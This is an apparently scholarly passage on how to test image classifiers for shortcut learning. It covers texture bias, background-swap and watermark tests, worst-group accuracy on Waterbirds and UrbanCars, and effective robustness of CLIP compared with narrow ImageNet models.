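| Which cue determines the answer when shape and texture disagree? | Geirhos and colleagues | Texture |
| Which cue costs the most accuracy when weakened? | Burgert and colleagues | Local shape |
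| Does the configuration of a silhouette matter? | Baker and Elder | Very little |
| Can networks recognise objects from broken contours? | Herzog and colleagues | Barely above chance |

All four results can be true of the same network. The title of Burgert and colleagues' paper claims more than their experiment supports, because weakening cues in ordinary photographs cannot show which cue the network would follow when cues conflict. But their results rule out the simpler idea that such a network needs fine surface texture for most of its correct answers.

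Researchers disagree about the cause of texture bias. Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that it comes from the architecture of convolutional networks without feedback, and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. The rise in shape bias from 22% to 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet is strong evidence against this claim if it is about which cue a network uses when texture and shape conflict. It is weaker evidence about global shape, because a network can recognise a cat from an ear and a paw without using the whole outline. Testing Kayyam's claim would require changing the training while keeping the architecture the same, and measuring the use of global shape instead of shape bias.

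### Shape in pretrained models

Of the models Burgert and colleagues compared, CLIP came closest to people. It kept 95.9% of its accuracy when they disrupted global shape, 75.8% when they disrupted local shape and 94.9% when they reduced texture. They suggest that learning from images with text leads to more human-like representations.

Their table also shows that a model can come close to CLIP's result without text or web-scale data. DeiT, a vision transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet, kept 73.0% with local shape disrupted, just under three points less than CLIP. ViT, another transformer of that size, was trained on a larger set of labelled images before ImageNet but kept only 63.6%, so the training procedure seems to matter a great deal.

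CLIP kept nearly all its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle broke up the normal arrangement, so its score also does not show that it recognises global shape. The silhouettes in the *iScience* study test this more directly. Models trained on images and text were more human-like overall than ordinary image classifiers, but according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they lost this advantage when the global shape was disturbed or was the only cue.

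A pretrained model may therefore also have a shape bias, choosing shape over texture in most conflicts, and still depend on local contours rather than global shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests the use of global shape without forcing a choice between shape and texture. It uses pairs of images made from the same pieces, each arranged to show a different object, so a model that ignores the arrangement cannot get both right. DINOv2 and some transformers trained with text were among the best models on this test.

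This result is more favourable to pretrained models than the silhouette result, but the anagrams keep detailed local parts, while a silhouette has only its contour. Pretrained models may be able to combine familiar parts into a whole but still struggle when those parts lack their usual detail. Better scores may also reflect training coverage, since web-scale data can include drawings and silhouettes.

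### Frequency shortcuts

Researchers can also look for texture cues without deciding in advance which patterns count as texture. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. A program can keep a chosen set of frequencies and discard the rest:

filtered image = F⁻¹( M · F(image) )

Here F is the Fourier transform, F⁻¹ converts the result back to an image, and M is 1 for the frequencies to keep and 0 for the others. If a model can recognise most images of a class from a small set of frequencies, it may have learned a frequency shortcut for that class.

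Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained Models Learn Shortcuts?*, developed a search for frequency shortcuts that is efficient enough for ImageNet. They found these shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers, and most corresponded to texture patterns. The shortcuts could support good accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests that largely preserved texture, but they reduced accuracy on renditions, where the texture changes.

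A classifier can therefore get a good OOD score by using the shortcut. For example, a classifier that relies on skin texture should do well on ImageNetV2, because the elephant photos in that dataset still show elephant skin.

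## Testing backgrounds, watermarks and rare combinations

Backgrounds and watermarks are easier to isolate than texture, which is part of an object's surface and hard to change without altering the object. A tester can replace only the grass behind a cow and see whether the classifier's answer changes. The tester can also sort unedited images by class and spurious feature, then score each group separately, such as cows on sand.

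### Swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a background test for ImageNet classifiers. They merged part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, with 450 test images each. A segmentation program cut out the object, and the researchers pasted it onto the background of another image. In the Mixed-Same set, the new background comes from an image of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from an image of a random class. The measure is

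background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Mixed-Same is needed as a control because pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can lower accuracy by themselves. Both sets contain these artefacts, so subtracting one accuracy from the other largely removes their effect.

| Test images | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
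| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Mixed-Same | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background gap | 14.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The second network's accuracy fell 19.9 points from the original images to Mixed-Rand, but 13.9 of those points were already lost when the background came from the right class. The gap between matching and random backgrounds can also mislead if it is reported without the two accuracies. Both networks were about equally accurate on random backgrounds, and the second has the smaller gap because it was less accurate on matching ones. Its low accuracy on images showing only the background is better evidence that it depends less on backgrounds.

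For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers also found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. This is a worst case, because they could choose from hundreds of backgrounds per class. They estimated that one network needed the background for about 35% of images, meaning that it classified the original correctly but failed on the version with a random background. Some of those failures must come from the editing. The network scored 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so more than a third of its decline occurred while the background still matched the class.

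Removing the background or the object creates other artefacts. A black box over the object reveals its size, as it did with the skin lesions. Apparently for this reason, a network trained on objects against black backgrounds classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, compared with 11% by chance. Xiao and colleagues avoided using a neural network to fill the hole, because it might have learned to fill a gap in a picture of a flower with an insect.

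*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and random noise, so that one can check whether a result depends on what replaces the background. It reports that recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related in meaning to the object. An average over random backgrounds therefore mixes mild mismatches with severe ones, and a classifier that recognises a cow in a forest may still fail to recognise one in a kitchen.

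### Adding a watermark

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a watermark shortcut in ImageNet that had gone unnoticed for years. A ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of cartons in the validation images, although its accuracy over all classes was 76%. Many training pictures of cartons had a Chinese watermark across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the validation pictures of cartons did.

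To test for the shortcut, the researchers made ImageNet-W by giving every ImageNet validation image a semi-transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times. They then measured the change in accuracy across all classes and for cartons alone.

| Model | Training | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all classes | Change, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
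| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| MAE | Self-supervised on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion images, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |
| CLIP | OpenAI's image–text pairs, zero-shot | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP | 400 million LAION pairs, zero-shot | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 |

Text across a picture should make a carton harder to recognise, so the rise in carton accuracy is strong evidence of a shortcut. The drop in accuracy over all classes is weaker evidence, because the text also covers part of every other object. The average probability that the ResNet-50 assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, which suggests that most of its new mistakes were answers other than "carton".

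A second watermark helps to separate the two effects. When the researchers wrote the English word "shortcut" instead, the ResNet-50 lost 6.4 points overall and gained 8 on cartons. With the Chinese numerals from one to six, it lost 6.1 points overall and gained 22 on cartons. Both watermarks lowered overall performance by about the same amount, but the Chinese one, which looks more like the watermarks on the training images, pushed the model much more strongly towards predicting a carton.

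The zero-shot CLIP models could have learned the association in pretraining, since LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, also contains watermarked cartons. The size of the effect is uncertain because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a 12-point gain in accuracy means six more cartons classified correctly. The average probability of "carton" on carton images rose by 13.8 points for the CLIP model trained on LAION but by 1.75 for OpenAI's version, so the evidence for a shortcut is much weaker in OpenAI's model.

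A watermark can also contain the name of a class. *SwordBench* (2026) adds words such as "church" to ImageNet photographs. On selected pairs of word and class, it reports large drops in accuracy for CLIP and SigLIP, both trained on images with text, but no drop for DINOv2. The paper suggests that DINOv2 ignores the words because it was trained without text. DINOv2 might still respond to other watermarks, since a model could associate a pattern of characters with cartons without being able to read it.

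### Average and worst-group accuracy

The second procedure leaves the test images unedited and reports worst-group accuracy, where each group is one combination of class and spurious feature. It requires a label for the spurious feature on every test image.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose by pasting images of birds onto different backgrounds. Gulls, ducks and similar species count as waterbirds, and all others as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds in a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

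A ResNet-50 that started from pretrained weights reached an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The example below shows how both can be true. Its group sizes are estimated from the proportions above, and the accuracies for the other three groups are invented to fit the average.

| Group | Images | Accuracy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,490 | 99% | 3,455 |
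| Landbird on water | 184 | 85% | 156 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,065 | 96% | 1,022 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 60% | 34 |
| All | 4,795 | 97.3% | 4,667 |

If the classifier got every waterbird on land wrong, its average accuracy would still be 96.6%. Sagawa and colleagues got a similar result when they stopped training after one pass through the data. Average accuracy was 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

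The fully trained network classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 exceptions, but failed on many new birds of the same kind. It had evidently memorised much of what it needed to classify the exceptions, as one would expect from Puli and colleagues' argument. A tester therefore has to compute worst-group accuracy on held-out images.

A low worst-group score does not establish a shortcut by itself, since waterbirds may be harder to recognise. Comparing accuracy within a class rules out that explanation. In the example, accuracy on waterbirds falls from 96% to 60% when they appear on land.

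The average also depends on how the tester weights the groups. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on each background in the test set, so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. For the average, they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. With the accuracies above and the same ratio of landbirds to waterbirds, an unweighted average over such a test set would be about 89% instead of 97.3%.

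### Two shortcuts in the same image

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two at once. Its classifier must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each car stands in the centre of an urban or country scene, with either an urban object (a fire hydrant or stop sign) or a country object (a cow or horse) on its right.

The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the 8,000 training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25%, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, which is about 20 images. All combinations are equally common in the test set.

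The researchers trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way, then applied methods that reduce reliance on a shortcut labelled in the training data. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues studied, concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss. Resampling changes how often each group appears. The table breaks down accuracy by which of the two cues pointed to the wrong class.

| Training | Same mix as training | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
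|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Resampling, background labelled | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Resampling, object labelled | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

With standard training, a wrong background lowered accuracy by 15.3 points and a wrong object by 11.2, but the two together lowered it by 69.2. When only one cue was wrong, the classifier could often still get the right answer from the other. Tests that change one cue at a time can therefore badly underestimate how much a classifier depends on shortcuts.

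Suppressing one shortcut strengthened the other. Group DRO with background labels nearly eliminated the effect of a wrong background, but the loss from a wrong object grew from 11.2 to 26.9 points. The opposite happened with object labels. This is probably because the object still matches the car 95% of the time within every group defined by car and background, so a classifier can do well in all of those groups by relying on the object.

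With group DRO using background labels, the classifier came to depend more on the object cue. Worst-group accuracy alone would have hidden this, because accuracy on images where both cues were wrong rose from 28.4% to 39.5%.

Other methods infer which images go against the shortcut from the mistakes of a briefly trained network. They had the same problem because the network learned the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, its answers matched the background on 82.6% of the validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Using the network after one pass, one of these methods, EIIL, reduced the drop from a wrong background to 4.2 points but increased the drop from a wrong object to 24.7 points. Using the network after two passes, the drops were 21.5 and 6.8 points.

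The trade-off is common, but Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, slightly reduced both drops. Some of the increases that Li and colleagues count are also too small to mean much. For example, with Cutout, which hides part of each training image, the drop caused by a wrong background grew from 15.3 to 15.8 points. About 125 test images have only the background wrong, so half a point is less than one image.

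The effects were mostly smaller on ImageNet, where Li and colleagues measured watermark, texture and background together. The pretrained model SWAG had a background gap of 10.4 points with a linear probe and 4.4 after fine-tuning, compared with 5.4 for a narrow classifier of the same architecture. The gap therefore depends on both the encoder's pretraining and the method used to turn it into a classifier.

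### Small groups and missing labels

Worst-group accuracy depends on the images that are hardest to find. If a tester had drawn 1,000 images at random with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, about 12 would show a waterbird on land. Suppose the classifier gets 7 of them right. Wilson's formula for a 95% confidence interval, with p = 7/12, n = 12 and z = 1.96, is

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

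which gives an interval from 32% to 81%. The result is compatible with a severe shortcut and with a fairly mild one. Sagawa and colleagues' balanced test set avoids this. In one comparison they report a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 60% to 67%.

Reporting the lowest of several scores introduces a further error. UrbanCars has 500 test images in eight groups, or about 62 per group. If a classifier's true accuracy were 80% in every group, the measured scores would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the lowest of the eight would average about 73%, so one group would look weak even though all eight were equal. Testers can avoid this by choosing the worst group on validation images and measuring its accuracy on separate test images.

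Both procedures also miss cues that nobody thought to test. Imagine that the makers of UrbanCars had not noticed the second object and had drawn the test images like the training images. In the group with a wrong background, the object would still be right 95% of the time, so the standard classifier would score

0.95 × 82.3% + 0.05 × 28.4% = 79.6%

The tester would report a moderate weakness and miss that accuracy falls to 28.4% when the object is wrong too. The carton watermark went unnoticed in much the same way. Researchers found it after they noticed an unusually low score for one class, then examined the training images and which parts of them the network used.

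### When the background is real evidence

A background-swap test counts every changed answer as a failure, even though the background should sometimes affect the answer. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, measured how much the background contributes. In their method, an object detector draws boxes around possible objects, and a classifier classifies both the crop inside a box and the whole image. The method then weights the confidence by how clearly the detector found an object, and keeps the more confident answer.

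| Test | Classifier | Whole image | Crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SigLIP2 | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| FungiTastic (fungus species) | ConvNeXt | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers got them wrong) | ConvNeXt | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| ObjectNet | ConvNeXt | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | ResNet-50 | 88.5% | 92.1% | 91.4% |

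Removing the surroundings helped where they were unusual or misleading and hurt where they were informative. The fungus result is the clearest sign of useful context, since the classifier for crops had also trained on crops. Janouskova and colleagues explain that many fungi grow in particular conditions, which the background shows, and often near others of their kind. (The Waterbirds scores come from a corrected version of the dataset, so they are not comparable with the 60.0% above.)

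Some of these differences have other causes. SigLIP2 may have lost accuracy on ImageNet partly because the detector selected the wrong object. Cropping also enlarges the object. On ObjectNet, cropping to the middle of each picture raised accuracy from 25.7% to 37.5%, almost as much as cropping to the detected object did, so most of that improvement probably has little to do with misleading backgrounds. On ImageNet-A, the same central crop reached only 13.8%, so the background may explain more of the improvement there.

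A tester can avoid counting legitimate evidence as a shortcut by showing people the objects without their backgrounds and running the swap test only on the objects they recognise. If even specialists cannot name a fungus without seeing the tree beside it, a changed answer after the background swap is not evidence of a mistake.

### Choosing between the two procedures

An edit gives more direct evidence of cause, because the object is the same before and after. It also needs fewer images. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 of 100 objects on their usual backgrounds and 80 on unusual ones. If these are the same objects, and 12 answers changed from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the standard error of the 10-point difference is about 3.6 points. With a different set of 100 objects for each type of background, it would be 5 points.

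Editing therefore suits cues that a tester can add or remove cleanly, such as a watermark or a ruler beside a skin lesion. It needs a control edit that leaves similar artefacts without changing the cue's meaning, as Mixed-Same does. Sorting images into groups suits cues that testers cannot edit convincingly, such as the gender of a face in CelebA or the hospital that took an X-ray, because changing either would alter much else in the picture. Sorting also uses real images, so it can show whether the failure occurs under the conditions the classifier will meet, provided the tester can find enough images of the rare combinations.

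A published benchmark is a poor substitute for running either test on the classifier's own task. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that methods that did best on one benchmark often did poorly on another, and that some benchmarks did not measure performance meaningfully. They advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. For a wildlife camera, that might be Waterbirds, but a good score there would not show whether the classifier relied on a date stamp in the corner of the picture.

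## Comparing narrow and pretrained models at equal accuracy

Most of the tests so far compare a single classifier's performance on images with a cue intact and on images with the cue changed. Comparing a narrow classifier with a pretrained model is harder because the two usually also differ in overall accuracy. A model that recognises objects better will also recognise more of them in an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, even if it uses the same shortcuts as a weaker model.

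*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) describes two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B does better on the shifted test, but it lost 14 points where A lost 5. To judge which is more robust, a tester needs to know how well ordinary models that score 80% and 90% on the standard test would be expected to do on the shifted one.

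### The accuracy line

An ordinary model's accuracy on ImageNet usually predicts its accuracy on other test sets closely. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNetV2 rises almost linearly with accuracy on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues later tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and fitted lines to the 78 "standard" models, which were trained only on the usual ImageNet training set and without any technique meant to improve robustness. The line explained almost all of the variance in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (0.95). It fitted less well on frames from YouTube videos (0.83), whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

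*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this to more than 3,000 models and to other kinds of images. The fit was about as good for a remake of CIFAR-10's test set (0.997) and for satellite images from later years (0.984). Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods fell on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer, changing the training settings or using from 1% to 80% of the training images moved a CIFAR-10 model along the line but not off it. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) therefore rules out the sheer number of training images as the cause of CLIP's robustness.

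The lines are straighter when both accuracies are on a scale that stretches out the ends. On the ordinary scale, Recht and colleagues' formula predicts that a perfect ImageNet model would score 90.8% on ImageNetV2, and that a model with less than 18% on ImageNet would have a negative score. Taori and colleagues use the logit:

logit(a) = ln( a / (1 − a) )

On this scale, the step from 50% to 73% is about the same size as the step from 88% to 95%. Miller and colleagues use the probit, which has a similar shape and is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function.

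### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is how far a model lies above the line, in percentage points of OOD accuracy. Let β(x) be the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with in-distribution (ID) accuracy x:

logit(β(x)) = m · logit(x) + c

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

A proper baseline needs many models, but two are enough to illustrate the calculation. In Recht and colleagues' experiment, AlexNet scored 56.5% on ImageNet and 44.0% on ImageNetV2, and the best model scored 82.9% and 72.2%.

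1. The logits are 0.261 and −0.241 for AlexNet, and 1.579 and 0.954 for the best model.
2. The slope is m = (0.954 + 0.241)/(1.579 − 0.261) = 0.91, and the intercept is c = −0.241 − 0.91 × 0.261 = −0.48.
3. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 76.2%, which has a logit of 1.164. The line predicts 0.91 × 1.164 − 0.48 = 0.579, or 64.1% on ImageNetV2.
4. CLIP actually scores 70.1%, so its effective robustness is 70.1 − 64.1 = 6.0 points.

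A ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy scores 64.3%, almost exactly on the line. Taori and colleagues also put a ResNet-101 of that accuracy within a tenth of a point of the line they fitted to 78 models.

Taori and colleagues' hypothetical model A is 6.4 points above this line and model B is 6.0 points below it, although B has the higher OOD accuracy. Comparing the size of models' accuracy drops can also mislead, because drops shrink as ImageNet accuracy rises, even if nothing else about the models changes. The line predicts a drop of 12.8 points for a model with 70% accuracy on ImageNet but only 5.0 points for one with 95%.

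High effective robustness is not useful if the method makes the model less accurate on both tests. The ResNet-50 trained only on Stylized-ImageNet, which relied much more on shape than on texture, is an example. In Taori and colleagues' table, its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is 1.4 points, but its ImageNet accuracy is 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for a standard ResNet-50. Based on these figures and the two-model line, its ImageNetV2 accuracy would be about 14 points below the standard network's. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes, and ask that a method improve both effective and relative robustness.

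In 2020, few methods made networks more accurate on ImageNetV2 than their ImageNet accuracy predicted, a gain known as effective robustness. Networks that handled artificial noise and blur better than predicted had little of that advantage on ImageNetV2 (the correlation was 0.24). The main exception was training on more varied data, though its gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 percentage points, and the best of those trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained about 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images at Google did slightly worse than its ImageNet accuracy predicted.

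### Zero-shot CLIP against a ResNet-101

A year later, Radford and colleagues made the case for pretraining by comparing their best CLIP model, used zero-shot, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet that had the same ImageNet accuracy. Because the two models match on ImageNet, their OOD scores can be compared by simple subtraction, without a separate baseline.

| Test set | Images | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
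|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original test images | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 points |
| ImageNetV2 | Remake of the test set | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions and places | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

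The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a similar network scores near zero whatever rule it has learned. A CLIP model would classify some of them correctly simply because it makes different mistakes from the ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues also found that accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't follow a single linear trend with accuracy on ImageNet. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 stay close to chance, while above that point each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A.

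The sketches and renditions are a change of style for the ResNet-101, which saw few of them in training. They are less of a change for CLIP, because web data contain many drawings and paintings. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP did noticeably worse on renditions when trained only on photographs. Taori and colleagues had already measured an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R in models trained on extra data, and they also warned that those data might contain renditions.

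ObjectNet is better evidence. It consists of photographs that Radford and colleagues say are newer than CLIP's training data, so the model can't have seen copies of them. CLIP scores more than twice as high on it as the ResNet-101 does. Part of this gap comes from labels, since a zero-shot classifier can use ObjectNet's own class names, but switching to those names raised CLIP's score by only 2.3 points.

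The difference is small on ImageNetV2 because the ResNet-101 lost only 11.9 points there. CLIP lost 6.1, about half as many. Engstrom and colleagues attributed about eight points of the average narrow model's loss to harder images. If that estimate is right, CLIP must also be better at classifying hard images, so avoiding shortcuts can't explain all of its advantage on this set.

The match at 76.2% is also only approximate for the shifted tests, because it was measured over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while ObjectNet shares only 113 of them and ImageNet-R covers 200. CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, which would be strange if both tests had the same classes. Taori and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring in-distribution accuracy on only the classes in the shifted test. The two models may differ by some points on those classes, but hardly by enough to explain a difference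 of 40 points.

Other groups have since reproduced the advantage with models trained on public data. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compares CLIP models with narrow models on the five shifted sets in the table. The CLIP models were pretrained on several collections, including LAION's two billion image–text pairs and DataComp. Zero-shot CLIP models were the most robust for every type of image encoder.

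### What happens after training on ImageNet

CLIP and the ResNet-101 differ in their training images, objective, architecture and use of text, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. In *CLIP*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI also conjectured that models trained on a benchmark "cheat", like a student who has only studied past exam papers. To test this, Radford and colleagues fitted a linear probe to CLIP's frozen representations using the training images of the benchmark, ImageNet.

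| Test set | Change from zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 points |
| ImageNetV2 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 |
| ImageNet Sketch | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 |

ImageNet accuracy rose to 85.4%, but average accuracy fell slightly across seven shifted sets (these five and two made from videos). What the probe learned helped on ImageNet and its close copy but helped little on other sets.

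The improvement on ImageNetV2 looks like a gain in robustness until one applies the formula. For a model with 85.4% on ImageNet, the two-model line predicts 75.5% on ImageNetV2. The probe scored about 75.9%, so its effective robustness was 0.4 points, down from 6.0 for the zero-shot model. CLIP had become more accurate on ImageNetV2 and had almost rejoined the narrow models' line. (The prediction extends the line slightly beyond the better of its two models, so the 0.4 is approximate.)

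A probe's robustness advantage over narrow models shrank steadily as Radford and colleagues trained it on more labelled images. With 16 images per class, the probe matched the zero-shot classifier's accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust. With the full training set, it was about as robust as the best earlier ImageNet models.

These results support OpenAI's conjecture only in part. Fitting a probe on ImageNet raised CLIP's score on that benchmark without raising its scores on the others. But if optimising for ImageNet were the main reason the ResNet-101 scored 32.6% on ObjectNet, the probe should have brought CLIP's score much closer to that figure, and CLIP lost only 3.8 points. The probe could only reweight features that CLIP had already learned in pretraining, while the ResNet-101 had to learn all of its features from ImageNet. Most of the difference on ObjectNet therefore seems to come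 from the encoder.

### Where the line breaks

Effective robustness assumes that ordinary models with the same ID accuracy have about the same OOD accuracy. This assumption fails on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably.

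Even a simple change to the images can weaken the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original images and on the altered ones. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise independently to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, the R² was only 0.44. With noise of similar strength that had the same correlations between pixels as the images themselves, the R² was 0.93.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that OOD accuracy can fall as ID accuracy rises. They took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, which differed only in their random starting point, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, with ten random seeds. For almost every network, the retrained versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

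The differences in ID accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed each layer to respond to different features. These layers covered a much wider range of accuracies, which made it clear that OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy increased further.

Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns of varying strength on four of five other datasets without using the artificial penalty, which is evidence that the penalty did not create the trade-off. On Waterbirds, one of the four, ID and OOD accuracy peaked at different stages of training. They also show how a study can miss the pattern. When they kept only the Camelyon17 models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical band and the downward slopes were no longer visible.

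A strong shortcut should produce this kind of trade-off. In the earlier example with two imperfect cues, the classifier that used the spurious cue did better in distribution but far worse once that cue was reversed, so a line through the two classifiers would slope steeply downwards. Teney and colleagues therefore warn against choosing models by ID accuracy alone, which in this example would select the classifier that used the spurious cue.

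### What a clean line can hide

A close linear fit between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should worry a tester more than a poor fit. If a strong shortcut distorts or removes the linear relationship, a benchmark with a very close fit may not be testing a shortcut at all.

Miller and colleagues' own theory of the line suggests as much. Suppose that two classes are equally common and that d numbers describe each image. Within class y (+1 or −1), these numbers follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weight vector θ has length 1 then has the accuracy

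ID accuracy = Φ( θ·μ / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the new source, let the distance between the classes change by a factor α and the noise by a factor γ, and let the class means also move by a distance b in some direction Δ. Then

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b·(θ·Δ) / (γσ)

The first term gives the same straight line on the probit scale for every classifier. The second depends on θ, so it moves classifiers off that line. If Δ is a random direction in a high-dimensional space, it is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen beforehand, and the second term nearly vanishes.

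If the change of source weakens or reverses a spurious feature that classifiers use as a shortcut, Δ points along that feature rather than in a random direction, and θ·Δ measures how much weight a classifier gives it. Two classifiers with equal ID accuracy but different reliance on the feature will then have different OOD accuracies. So when thousands of very different models lie on one line, either the change hardly affects any spurious feature they use, or they all rely on it to a similar degree.

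ImageNetV2 probably belongs to the first kind, since it was built to match ImageNet as closely as possible. A gain there is weak evidence of whether a model still needs grass to recognise a cow. ObjectNet may be closer to the second kind. Its backgrounds are random, so relying on them should reduce accuracy, yet narrow models still follow a fairly tight line. They were all trained on the same photographs, so they may have learned similar shortcuts. ObjectNet is therefore more useful than ImageNetV2 for comparing CLIP with narrow models, though, as with any change of source, the score can't be used to tell which shortcut made the difference.

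The theory also allows for models above the line. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining data may contain information about the change Δ, in which case the classifier is no longer independent of it. This applies to a model that has seen cows on beaches in pretraining.

### Choosing the baseline

A model's effective robustness depends on which models set the baseline. Miller and colleagues drew two lines relating accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set to accuracy on its remake, one for models trained on CIFAR-10 and one for models trained on ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet models could still classify the pictures because the ten classes also exist in ImageNet. They lost less accuracy on the remake, so their line was higher. Two zero-shot CLIP models fell between the lines, so their effective robustness is slightly positive relative to the CIFAR-10 models but negative relative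 to the ImageNet models, which, like CLIP, had never trained on CIFAR-10.

Pretraining does not always change the relationship between a model's in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On satellite images, models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned were more accurate on both measures than models trained from scratch, but they stayed on the same line relating the two. On camera-trap pictures, the fine-tuned models followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet helps a model handle varied viewpoints, which is useful for new camera traps but not for satellite images, which are always taken from directly above. For the camera traps, the line is a weak fit even for models trained from scratch, with an R² of 0.536.

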